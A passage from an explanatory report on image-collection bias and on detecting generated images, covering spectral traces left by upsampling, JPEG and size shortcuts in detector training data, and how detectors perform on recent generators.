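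Earlier controls had not ruled out this cue. Zeng and colleagues limited the shorter side of every picture to 500 pixels and saw little change, but that limit does not change pictures that were already smaller. An autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, can smooth away JPEG traces, but an enlarged thumbnail will probably still look blurred afterwards.

Liu and He's test on shrunken pictures is a stronger control. At 64 by 64 pixels, the finest wave has 32 cycles per image, so even a thumbnail 100 pixels wide has detail at every frequency that remains. Accuracy was still 78.4%, so high accuracy does not require the empty band, although fainter traces of the first resizing may remain.

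Accuracy fell by only 6 points in that experiment, compared with 13 to 18 in Saleknia and Sabokrou's milder one. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Liu and He used a million pictures from each collection, but Saleknia and Sabokrou used 10,000, which gave their networks less opportunity to learn subtler differences in content.

Liu and He's accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per collection to 84.7% with a million. Saleknia and Sabokrou also suggest that more training pictures help because they give the network a better estimate of each collection's range of sizes. This is unlikely, because in their own measurements 2,000 pictures already matched the full distribution of sizes almost perfectly.

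To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the pictures into three groups by similarity of their DINOv2 features, without using the collection labels. Under the best matching of groups to collections, 47% of the pictures were in the group matched to their own collection. They conclude that most of the apparent difference in content disappears. But grouping picks out the largest differences among pictures, which need not be differences between collections, so it can miss a difference that a trained classifier would find. Captions alone gave 63.8%, so 47% underestimates what content can contribute.

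Together, the controls show that the collections differ in content by more than the grouping suggests, and that networks can also use original size when it is available. It is still unclear how much of the 85% accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on size, because the cues overlap and their accuracies can't be added or subtracted. Training on collections matched for original size would answer this more directly.

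The collections that are hardest to separate show why such matching is needed. Liu and He tried all twenty combinations of three collections from a set of six, and accuracy was below 80% only in the four that included both DataComp and LAION. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that these two have similar ranges of image sizes. Both collections also come from the same web crawl and were filtered similarly, so their content should be similar too.

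### How enlarging a picture changes its spectrum

Generative networks also enlarge pictures while making them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network, which learns to distinguish those pictures from photographs. The generator typically starts with a small grid of values and doubles its width and height several times.

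The simplest way to double the number of pixels in a row is to put a zero after every pixel, which adds a second copy of each original wave at a higher frequency. When the four-pixel row from the start of the report, 10, 6, 2, 2, is doubled this way, the wave with one cycle reappears with three cycles and equal power, and the mean reappears at the finest frequency as an alternation of light and dark pixels. In two dimensions, such copies look like a fine grid or checkerboard.

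Filling the gaps more smoothly weakens the copies. The last column compares the three-cycle copy with the one-cycle wave, treating the row as a ring.

| New pixels | Resulting row | Relative power of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10, 0, 6, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 100% |
| Same as the pixel before | 10, 10, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 17% |
| Average of the two neighbours | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 6 | 3% |

With a 1/f² spectrum, a wave with three cycles should have one ninth of the power of a wave with one, or 11%. The first two methods leave too much power at the higher frequency and the third leaves too little. A generator follows the doubling with learned filters that can correct these errors, but small filters can't adjust one frequency band without affecting its neighbours. Fine waves also account for little of a photograph's variance, so training may do little to correct errors in them.

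Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, found heavy distortions in the frequency spectra of faces generated by several GANs. An up-convolution is an enlarging step combined with a learned filter. Early detectors averaged the spectrum over orientation and looked for an unusual falloff at high frequencies. Dzanic and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, also used this falloff to detect generated images.

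Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies*, traced the discrepancy largely to the generator's last enlarging step. They found that a different enlarging method could avoid it, so it is not inherent to generative networks. A detector that relies on the spectral falloff can therefore fail on images from a generator that uses a different method.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, compared photographs of faces with pictures from two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN. Each GAN had its own pattern of deviations, which generally grew towards high frequencies. The researchers then trained four detectors on ProGAN pictures, and these did well on new ProGAN pictures but poorly on StyleGAN pictures. Removing high frequencies from all the pictures lowered accuracy on ProGAN but, for two of the four detectors, considerably improved it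 on StyleGAN.

In another test, a small detector's accuracy on StyleGAN pictures rose for about six passes through the training data and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to networks' tendency to learn low frequencies first. But that tendency concerns the frequency of the function a network computes, not spatial frequency, so it does not predict this result. A simpler explanation is that the detector gradually fitted details found only in ProGAN's pictures.

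### Detecting the file instead of the generator

A detector can also succeed without using any trace of the generator. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt et al., 2024) examined GenImage, a large collection for training detectors. Its photographs were JPEG files of many sizes, while its generated images were uncompressed and came in a few fixed sizes. Detectors trained on it partly relied on these differences in compression and size, so they might label an uncompressed photograph as generated or miss a generated image saved as a JPEG.

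The differences in compression and size were a cue that came from how someone had assembled the collection, like the blurred backgrounds in Corel's animal photographs. Removing them made two standard detectors better at recognising pictures from generators they had not trained on. The detectors had therefore been relying on the shortcut instead of learning more useful traces.

However, sensitivity to compression can help a detector. Stojnić and colleagues detected generated pictures using features from the networks they had trained on ImageNet pictures with class-dependent JPEG settings. These networks did noticeably better than one trained on the original ImageNet, which was right only 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that the artificial link between class and compression had made the networks sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

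They also found that generated pictures may reproduce the traces found in photographs. They trained networks on Stable Diffusion pictures, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The networks' features still contained about as much information about compression and resizing as those of a network trained on real photographs, so generators apparently learn some traces of processing along with the objects. This complicates another of Zeng and colleagues' results, in which networks distinguished the output of generators trained separately on YFCC, CC and DataComp with 77.6% accuracy. The generated pictures had never been through a camera, but they could have contained camera traces that the generators learned from their training photographs.

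### Detectors and the generators of 2025 and 2026

Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps. They leave different traces than GANs do. According to *GenSyn10* (2026), detectors trained on GAN pictures fail on diffusion pictures, and vice versa.

Most released detectors do very badly on images from current generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen detectors on an equal mix of photographs and images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Eleven of them called more than 92% of the photographs real, but they also called at least 88% of the generated images real.

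Ding and colleagues saved every picture as a JPEG to make compression less useful as a cue. They also matched the photographs to the generated pictures by topic. These precautions help, but they don't make the files equivalent, because photographs from the web have often been compressed before, and saving them again does not erase traces of the earlier compression.

Retraining on 12,660 of the new pictures greatly raised accuracy. The best result was 88.5%, from Ding and colleagues' own detector, MAFDNet. One part examines local patterns in texture and colour, and the other averages amplitudes and phase differences over rings and directions in the Fourier spectrum. The spectral part alone reached 70.6%, and the local part alone 80.9%. Spectral statistics therefore still help to identify current generators, but less than local patterns do. The 70.6% may understate their value, because the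 spectral part first halves the width of each 256-pixel crop, discarding the finest frequencies.

Ding and colleagues then tested the retrained detectors on DailyBench, another collection with images from recent generators. The table shows the share of each kind of picture that the detectors labelled correctly.

| Detector | Photographs, AIGI-26 | Photographs, DailyBench | Generated, AIGI-26 | Generated, DailyBench |
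|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 76% | 10% | 98% | 94% |
| UnivFD | 78% | 14% | 79% | 92% |
| AIDE | 86% | 21% | 88% | 84% |
| NPR | 71% | 77% | 70% | 49% |
| MAFDNet | 90% | 74% | 87% | 65% |

Three of these detectors failed mainly on the photographs, calling most of them generated, and new generators can't explain those errors. The photographs in AIGI-26 all came from one web collection, LAION-Aesthetics, so the detectors may have learned to recognise that collection and call everything else generated. If so, they were doing the same task as in Torralba and Efros's game, identifying which collection an image came from, but with only two collections. NPR and MAFDNet lost more accuracy on generated pictures, as one would expect if they depended on traces of the generators they had trained on.

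MAFDNet's overall accuracy was 69.8% on DailyBench and 68.3% on a third collection, Treasure-37, where it misclassified almost half of the photographs as generated. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing detectors performed worse on pictures from two recent generators, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

Some detectors transfer much better. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on fourteen generators that their own detector, FOX, had not trained on. They measured the AUC, which is the percent chance that a detector scores a random generated picture above a random photograph, so guessing gives 50. SPAI flags pictures with unusual spectra.

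| Generator | SPAI | SPAI, retrained on FOX's data | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 5 | 97.4 | 85.4 | 99.8 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 90.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.8 | 94.9 | 97.3 |
| Average of fourteen | 81.2 | 82.9 | 97.4 |

The newest generators were tested alongside a different set of photographs, so the generated pictures may not account for all of the drop in SPAI's scores. FOX handled the same change much better. AUC measures how well a detector ranks pictures, so a detector with a high AUC can still make many errors if its threshold is wrong for a new collection.

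FOX adds a few trained weights to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On five older generators, unmodified DINOv3 features had an average AUC of 98.8, compared with 88.1 for CLIP's. Stojnić and colleagues had found the DINO family less sensitive than CLIP to traces of compression and camera settings. Greater sensitivity to these traces is therefore not the only thing that can help detect generated pictures, though it did help in their experiment.

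The pictures used to decide when to stop training also mattered. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues used held-out pictures from the training collection, the average AUC on the five older generators was 95.0. It rose to 99.7 when they used a separately gathered collection. Both versions scored 99.9 on the held-out pictures.
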